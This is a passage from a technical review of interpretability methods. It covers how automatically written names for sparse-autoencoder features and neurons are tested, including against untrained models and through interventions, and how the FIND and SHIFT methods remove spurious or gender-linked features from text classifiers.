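A name passed if its MCC was at least 0.7. For example, a model that finds eight of the ten active passages and wrongly marks one inactive passage as active gets $70/\sqrt{9900} = 0.70$, just enough to pass.

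In the standard test, the active passages were the strongest ones. In the harder test, Shen drew them evenly from weak to strong activations.

| Prediction task | Kind of feature | Number | Passed standard test | Passed harder test | Median MCC, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | SAE features | 162 | 46% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Completion | Neurons | 92 | 25% | 7% | 0.31 |
| Completion | Random directions | 162 | 20% | 4% | 0.23 |
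| Enrolment | SAE features | 107 | 38% | 16% | 0.50 |
| Enrolment | Neurons | 28 | 18% | 7% | 0.35 |
| Enrolment | Random directions | 107 | 16% | 7% | 0.30 |

Every kind of feature looked much better on the standard test than on the harder one. For the completion task, almost half of the SAE features that passed the standard test failed the harder one, as did an even larger share of the neurons and random directions. One random direction in five got a name that passed the standard test, so a readable name with a good score on top passages is weak evidence that a feature is special.

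SAE features still had a clear advantage for completion. For enrolment, the evidence from the harder test is weaker, because there were only 28 neurons and the difference between them and SAE features could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.12$).

Testing features against human labels avoids relying on the language model's names for them. Experts had annotated the entry criteria of 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. Shen picked the best single feature for each attribute on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. SAE features detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons.

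Readable features weren't necessarily better predictors. The classifier based on random directions had a balanced accuracy of 62.9 per cent for completion, against 64.8 per cent with SAE features, a difference that could be due to chance. The study covers one layer of one model and only clinical text, so it is a limited test of SAEs in general. The same language model wrote and tested the names, so vague names may have worked better for it than they would for another reader.

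Shen also tried a generation test, counting how often newly written passages pushed a feature above half of its usual maximum. Neurons and random directions scored well only because almost any text activated them. Even on passages written for a different feature's name, they succeeded 36 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for SAE features.

### Readable features in untrained models

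Comparing an SAE with a random dictionary shows whether the SAE finds more than arbitrary directions would, but not whether its features would be readable even if the model had learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*) tested this by training SAEs on models that had never learned a language.

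They used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings kept;
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, even if the token had occurred before.

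Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE and took the fuzzing test. The score was the probability that the model was more confident about a correctly marked passage than about an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model, the trained version's scores overlapped with those of the three random versions across the layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The random versions scored relatively low only for small models such as the one with 70 million parameters.

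The reason may be that the control, a random network, still receives the same vector each time a token occurs, and its layers preserve much of what distinguishes that token from others. In the simplest case, a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $D$ is a matrix and $z$ has only a few non-zero entries. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into $Wx = (WD)z$, which still depends on the same few entries, so an SAE could find them in either vector. In experiments with artificial data, small random networks seemed to make this sparse structure easier to find, but Heap and colleagues leave open how much this explains their results.

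Their examples fit the idea that the SAE mostly recovers single tokens. In an untrained model, one feature was active on "papers" in texts about sandpaper, vehicle documents and student essays. In a model with random weights, another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. A word cloud for either feature would be easy to read, with one large word.

To measure this, they used entropy, as van der Linden and colleagues did for words and classes. Here it measures how widely a feature's activation in its strongest passages is spread over different tokens, and it is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but tended to stay lower in the random models. The trained models also had some features with both high entropy and good descriptions, so the SAEs found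 something that training had added, although the average scores didn't show it.

Earlier studies seem to conflict with this result. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found much more meaningful features in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that they also saw a gap in small models. They add that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare in the data.

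The result means that we can't judge what a model has learned by counting its readable features, unless a random version of the same model has far fewer. Heap and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the SAE features of trained models meaningless. The readable patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for random directions in BERT call for similar caution.

EleutherAI's simple test for single-token features places an activating token among 19 random tokens and checks whether the feature is still active. A feature for "papers" would usually pass, but the feature for "stop" would almost always fail because the negation it depends on would be missing.

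### Testing what the feature does

A summary can predict a feature's activations perfectly without showing what the feature does in the model. Suppose the label "stop after don't or won't" has full precision and recall for a feature, and that after "don't stop" the model gives the next word "until" a probability of 20 per cent. If ablating the feature lowers that probability to 5 per cent, the feature helped to predict "until". If the probability stays at 20 per cent, the label is still accurate, but the feature made no difference to this prediction. Another feature may carry the same information, or the model may use this one for something else.

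Amplifying the feature can reveal effects that ablation misses, but a very high activation may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses a third kind of intervention, which swaps activations between texts. The model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers run it on "The year after 2000 is", record the activation of a neuron that supposedly represents years, and insert this value while the model processes the first text. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to "2001". The score is the share of text pairs for which the output changes as expected.

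Researchers tested groups of neurons on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their written explanations had about as much effect as random neurons. Only the explanations about numbers did better. Neurons chosen by how well their activations matched the relevant words had a much larger effect, so activations can help to locate what the model uses, but the written explanations had lost that information. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

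*FADE* has a fourth score, faithfulness, for the effect on the output. The model continues random texts with the feature set to several different strengths, and a language model judges how many continuations contain the described concept. If $R_0$ is the share when the feature is off and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

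If the concept appears in 5 per cent of continuations with the feature off and in 24 per cent at the best strength, the score is 0.2. SAE features scored about that. In the comparison of the four kinds of description, those made from promoted tokens scored 0.29 and the other three each scored 0.21. Neurons in the same model scored between 0.009 and 0.025, depending on the layer. Because the formula takes the best of several strengths, a small positive score can arise by chance. The formula also can't measure how well a feature suppresses a concept.

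Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, measures whether a description becomes easier to guess from the model's output. A scoring model calculates the probability of the description $z$ after reading a text written with the intervention, $i$, and after reading a normal one, $g$. The score is the average difference,

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\right].$$

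If the description's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, its log probability rises by $\log 3 = 1.10$. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe but uninformative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same intervention strength, which they define as the average change in the model's predictions.

One feature of Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, close to guessing, but made the model write words about reputation. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. EleutherAI describes a similar case, a feature that was active on various function words and punctuation but promoted "her", "she" and "herself". A word cloud of its active tokens would have looked like noise, and a test based on activations would have rejected the feature as uninterpretable.

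### A short test protocol

For a summary that somebody intends to rely on, a reasonable test has five parts:

1. **Held-out texts.** From documents that played no part in making the summary, draw 100 texts that fit it and 100 that activate the feature. Use the first set for precision and the second for recall. Take the activating texts from several bands of activation strength and report recall for each band. With 100 texts, a result of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points.
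2. **A second corpus.** Repeat the test on a different kind of text and keep the results separate. "Stop" may follow "don't" often in song lyrics and rarely in legal documents.
3. **Near-miss texts.** Change one element at a time. For the "stop" feature, use "stop" without a negation, "don't" without "stop", and "don't quit", which has a similar meaning but a different word.
4. **A random baseline.** Give the same test to summaries that belong to other features, and to summaries of random directions made in the same way. If the claim is about what the model has learned, add an untrained copy of the model.
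5. **An intervention.** Write down what should happen to the output, then ablate the feature in texts where it is active and amplify it in neutral ones. Do the same to a few other features at equal strength, to see how much of the change any intervention would cause.

A summary that passes the first four parts and fails the last can still be used to find texts that activate the feature, but not to decide which feature to switch off.

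## Using word clouds to find and remove bad features

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran the fullest test of using word clouds to remove bad features. In their FIND method, people look at a word cloud for each feature of a text classifier, and the method switches off the features whose clouds don't fit how the classifier uses them.

They tested FIND on small convolutional networks with 30 features, which came from ten filters each for two-, three- and four-word phrases. For each task, they trained three networks from different random starting points and averaged the results. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered the question about each cloud.

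### How FIND switches a feature off

The last layer of the classifier multiplies the features $f$ by class weights $W$. FIND adds a mask $Q$ of the same shape as $W$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left((W \odot Q) f + b\right).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. All entries of $Q$ start at 1, and setting column $i$ to zero disables feature $i$ for every class.

Suppose a classifier for nurses and surgeons has one feature for "patient care" and another for "she", with activations of 2 and 3 on some biography. The weights are 0.5 and 0.8 for nurse, and 0.1 and −0.2 for surgeon. Leaving out $b$, the scores are 3.4 for nurse and −0.4 for surgeon, so the classifier gives a 98 per cent probability that the person is a nurse. Masking the "she" feature changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.2, and the probability drops to 69 per cent.

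FIND then retrains the last layer on the original training texts, keeping the mask and the lower layers fixed. This can let the remaining features partly make up for the removed ones. But because the texts are the same, the last layer can also learn to rely more on any remaining feature that carries the unwanted signal.

### Can crowd workers tell useful features from useless ones?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people could recognise useful features from the clouds. They trained networks on just 500 Yelp restaurant reviews or 100 Amazon product reviews, so that some features would be useful and others would overfit. For Yelp, workers said whether a cloud was mostly or partly positive, mostly or partly negative, or neither. An answer scored up to 2 points for agreeing with the class that the feature supported in the network, and as low as −2 for contradicting that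 class. For Amazon, workers chose one of four categories or none. The researchers then sorted the features by average score into three groups of ten.

The table gives the macro F1, a version of F1 in which every class counts equally, after removing different groups and retraining. The last two columns are for the bidirectional LSTMs with their paired clouds.

| Features removed | Convolutional, Yelp | Convolutional, products | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, products |
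|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Best ten | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Worst ten | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| All but the best ten | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.752 |
| All but the middle ten | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| All but the worst ten | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |

For the convolutional networks, the workers' ranking was clearly informative. The networks scored 0.705 on Yelp and 0.754 on products with only the ten features ranked best, compared with 0.599 and 0.556 with only the ten ranked worst.

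There is much less evidence that removing bad features improves a classifier. On Yelp, removing the ten worst features raised macro F1 by 0.011, less than the standard deviation of about 0.04 across the three networks. The gain came from positive reviews, where F1 rose from 0.666 to 0.730. On products, removing the ten worst slightly reduced the score, so even those features held some useful information.

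The experiment also doesn't show that anybody needed to read the clouds. A filter that picks out strongly positive phrases will probably have both a readable cloud and a large difference between its class weights. One Yelp feature in the middle group had weights of 0.137 for positive and −0.135 for negative, a difference of 0.272. The feature from the first section that some people misread as positive was in the worst group, and its weights differed by only 0.176. Ranking these two features by weight difference alone would put them in the same order as the workers did. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues didn't compare the workers' ranking with one based on weights.

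Ranking the LSTM's features by their word clouds was unreliable on Yelp. Removing the ten features ranked best barely changed the score, while removing the middle ten lowered it by 0.014. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the clouds were inaccurate, but also noticed that the features were highly redundant, because removing 20 of the 30 never lowered the Yelp score by more than 0.04. If other features can replace the best ten after retraining, even a perfect ranking would look poor in this test. On products, the effects of removing one group at a time did follow the expected order.

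### Gender bias in biographies and tweets

Next, they used FIND to reduce gender bias. One set of networks classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. Most surgeons in the data were men and most nurses were women, so the networks often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Another set detected abusive tweets in the Waseem dataset, where classifiers tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive.

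They measured bias with the false positive equality difference (FPED),

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t \in \{\text{male}, \text{female}\}} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|,$$

where FPR is the false positive rate on all texts and $\text{FPR}_t$ the rate on texts with words such as "he" or "she" for group $t$. If a classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of all harmless tweets, 25 per cent of those that mention women and 5 per cent of those that mention men, FPED is $0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20$. FNED is the same measure for false negatives. A classifier that flags everything has an FPED of zero, so these measures need an accuracy score next to them.

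For each word cloud, workers chose the class it was relevant to or answered that it could be either. FIND disabled a feature if the majority didn't choose the class that the feature's weights supported. Workers were instructed not to treat gender words as evidence for either class.

| Task and rule | Features removed, on average | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: none | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
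| Biographies: workers | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies: stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Tweets: none | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Tweets: workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Tweets: stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The workers' choices reduced the bias for biographies but increased it for tweets. In both tasks, some of the remaining features responded to both gender and the intended class. One biography feature responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", and a tweet feature responded to "these girls are terrible". Workers who followed the instructions would ignore "she", see "nursing students" and correctly answer "nurse", so the feature would stay in the network. They could see the gendered words in the cloud, but they were asked about relevance rather than bias.

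This may also explain why the bias in tweets went up. Once the irrelevant features were removed, the retrained last layer had to rely more on the remaining ones, including features that mixed abuse with words for women.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained gendered words, even if they also contained words about the job or abuse. For biographies, this reduced both measures further with almost no additional loss in performance. The annotator disabled only slightly more features than the workers had, so the further improvement probably came from a better choice of which features to disable.

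For tweets, the stricter rule reduced the bias below its original level, but macro F1 fell by 0.040. Most of the loss was in detecting abuse, where F1 fell from 0.682 to 0.614. When the same networks were tested on comments by Wikipedia editors, the rule reduced FNED, left FPED about the same, and lowered macro F1 by about 0.01. But the original networks were already very poor at detecting abuse in these comments, with an F1 of just 0.179.

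The stricter rule came from studying the clouds after the workers had finished, and one person applied it. It is a good suggestion for how to ask the question, but it needs to be tested on new data with more annotators.

### Applying a classifier to different texts

Training texts often contain clues that don't work elsewhere. For example, networks trained to separate posts in the atheism and Christianity groups of the 20 Newsgroups dataset learned to treat the names "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider" as signs of atheism. Those names don't help classify web pages that other people wrote about religion.

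Workers answered the same kind of question as for the biographies, and their answers led FIND to disable an average of 14.33 of the 30 features. Macro F1 on other newsgroup posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on web pages from outside the collection it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. F1 for atheist web pages rose by about 15 points. This is FIND's most convincing practical result, since it improved performance on the texts where the original networks performed worse.

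The benefit was much smaller for networks trained on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, because most of their original features were already relevant to sentiment. FIND disabled six features, including one for the pattern "my … year old". Parents often write things like "my 3 year old son loves this" in positive reviews, but a child's age isn't a reason to call a product good. Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews, but rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products.

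### What FIND's design leaves open

FIND didn't compare word clouds with any other display. A ranked list of the same phrases would probably have worked as well, because it would have contained the same evidence, and the studies of how people read clouds suggest that lists are at least as good for recognising a theme. Researchers could test this by showing the same features as clouds, lists or full sentences to different groups of workers. With ten answers per feature, each display would require 300 answers per network.

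The experiments on bias and on outside texts also lack a random control. Disabling almost half of a network's features simplifies it, which could reduce overfitting regardless of which features are disabled. This is plausible for the newsgroup networks, which had only 863 training texts. Repeatedly disabling 14 random features, retraining, and testing on the religious web pages would show how much of the gain came from the workers' choices.

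The reported scores also combine the effects of removing features and retraining. Testing the model with the features masked but no retraining, and with extra training but no mask, would separate the two effects.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that their method may show workers sensitive information if the word clouds come from private training texts. Collecting ten answers per feature would also take 7,680 judgements for a model the size of BERT-base, so they suggest removing whole attention heads instead, since there are fewer of them. Another option is to make the last layer use fewer features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), the features used by such a sparse layer had clearly positive or negative word clouds, while the word clouds for features used by a dense layer were more mixed.

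Polysemantic features are harder to handle because the mask removes a whole feature even if only one of its patterns is harmful. The feature for "she supervises nursing students" is a mild example, since removing the gender signal also removes evidence about nursing. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues expected FIND to work better with representations that separate such patterns.

### SHIFT: the same idea with SAE features

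Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide that kind of representation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). As in FIND, a person judges the features and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task.

They tested it on biographies of professors and nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. The balanced test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear layer on top of the small model Pythia-70M, and the procedure had four steps:

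1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training texts depends on each SAE feature, and keep the most important ones.
2. Inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear layer on the same biased texts.

For the first step, they used gradients, as in integrated gradients, to estimate the effect of setting a feature's activation $a$ to zero, instead of running the model again for every feature. This left 67 features to inspect, out of more than half a million in the 16 SAEs. This selection misses features that hardly matter on the training texts but cause errors elsewhere.

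Marks and colleagues judged the 67 features by hand and removed 55. For each feature, they looked at strongly activating tokens and passages from the Pile, and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they switched the feature off. They didn't use word clouds. They removed one feature because it responded to words about women in biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

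| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

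The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy. SHIFT without retraining predicted profession as accurately as removing the 55 features that mattered most for predicting gender, and was more accurate on the worst group. With retraining, it nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT used no balanced data.

The comparison with neurons supports the use of SAEs. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. They also asked machine learning researchers from an online group to rate the interpretability of SAE features and neurons from 0 to 100. The most important SAE features for this task averaged 81.5, while the most important neurons averaged 36.0.

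Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals that nobody has identified in advance. But they built the training set around gender, so they knew what to look for. People who didn't know might have kept some of the 55 features. Marks and colleagues also didn't compare their results with removing 55 of the 67 features at random.

### What later tests found

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, they gave the model five passages that activated the feature and five tokens it promoted, and asked it to rate how closely the feature was related to each concept. Cohen's kappa between the model's ratings and human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.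 The researchers had used 60 human-labelled examples to improve the model's instructions, so agreement on new features could be lower.

They also found that a newer type of SAE at a single layer of Pythia-70M reached 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the original 16 SAEs. Their classifiers for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, mostly relied on profession despite the biased training set. The classifier for professors and nurses was 86 per cent accurate on profession and 64 per cent on gender, so the researchers removed profession features to make it better at predicting gender. A classifier's reliance on gender also depended on training settings such as the batch size, so it makes sense to check that a classifier has a bias before looking for features to remove.

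Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a score for SAEs, which *SAEBench* (2025) adopted as part of a standard set of tests:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

The biased classifier has an accuracy of $A_{\text{before}}$ with all its features and $A_{\text{after}}$ once some are removed, while a classifier trained for the intended task reaches $A_{\text{ideal}}$. In the profession results of Marks and colleagues without retraining, removing features closes $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$ of the gap between $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{ideal}}$. In the benchmark, software picks the features by their effect on a classifier for the unwanted signal, so nobody has to read a summary. This method requires labels for the unwanted signal, such as each person's gender.

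Chanin (2026) concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that this score shouldn't be used to evaluate SAEs. When the test removed 500 features, the score fell as the SAEs received more training. When it removed ten, the score still fell for two of four SAEs. In an artificial model with known features, SAEs that recovered those features better tended to get lower scores when the test removed many of them. Karvonen and colleagues had seen scores rise during training, but they removed 50 features and trained on 200 million tokens, while Chanin trained on up to 1.5 billion.

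Removing SAE features can still make a classifier less biased, but a successful repair is weak evidence that the removed features were well separated or correctly described.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tests how a related intervention changes a language model's own answers, rather than those of a separate classifier. It removes features that link gender with professions and checks the model on 720 pronoun questions, 240 of which go against gender stereotypes. According to the paper, removing features chosen by attribution reduced gender bias without harming the model's general abilities. This supports the basic approach but doesn't test SHIFT directly.

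The most direct recent test is *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which applies SHIFT to biography classifiers based on two larger models. Each cell below gives profession accuracy, then accuracy for the worst group.

| Classifier | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| SHIFT, without retraining | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
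| SHIFT, with retraining | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| Probe on a few SAE features | 90.5% / 87.5% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

For the larger models, removing features was no longer enough by itself. In Gemma 2 2B, it reduced agreement with gender from 79.5 to 51.6 per cent, close to chance, but raised profession accuracy by only about three points. The classifier had learned its weights when gender was available, and they probably fitted the remaining features badly. Retraining fixed this, so it is essential for these models. FIND always retrains, and its results may depend on that step just as much.

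Yin and colleagues also tried a quicker way to choose the features, using a sparse linear regression to find those that best predict the classifier's target. For Gemma 2 9B, this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and accuracy after retraining was similar. Neither time includes the time a person spends reading the features.

The concept bottleneck's results leave it unclear whether that reading is worth the effort. The method compares each text with a list of concepts and classifies it from the similarities alone. For the concepts, Marks and colleagues used only 20 keywords about the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "faculty" and "sabbatical". SHIFT with retraining was clearly better for Pythia-70M and somewhat better for Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 9B, the concept bottleneck scored about one point lower on profession and one point higher for the worst group.

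Listing relevant concepts is much quicker than judging dozens of features, but it works only if somebody can say in advance what the classifier should use. Reading features is more promising for problems that nobody expected. FIND's newsgroup experiment is better evidence for this than SHIFT's biography experiment, because FIND's workers only had to say which class each word cloud suited, and the question didn't mention personal names.
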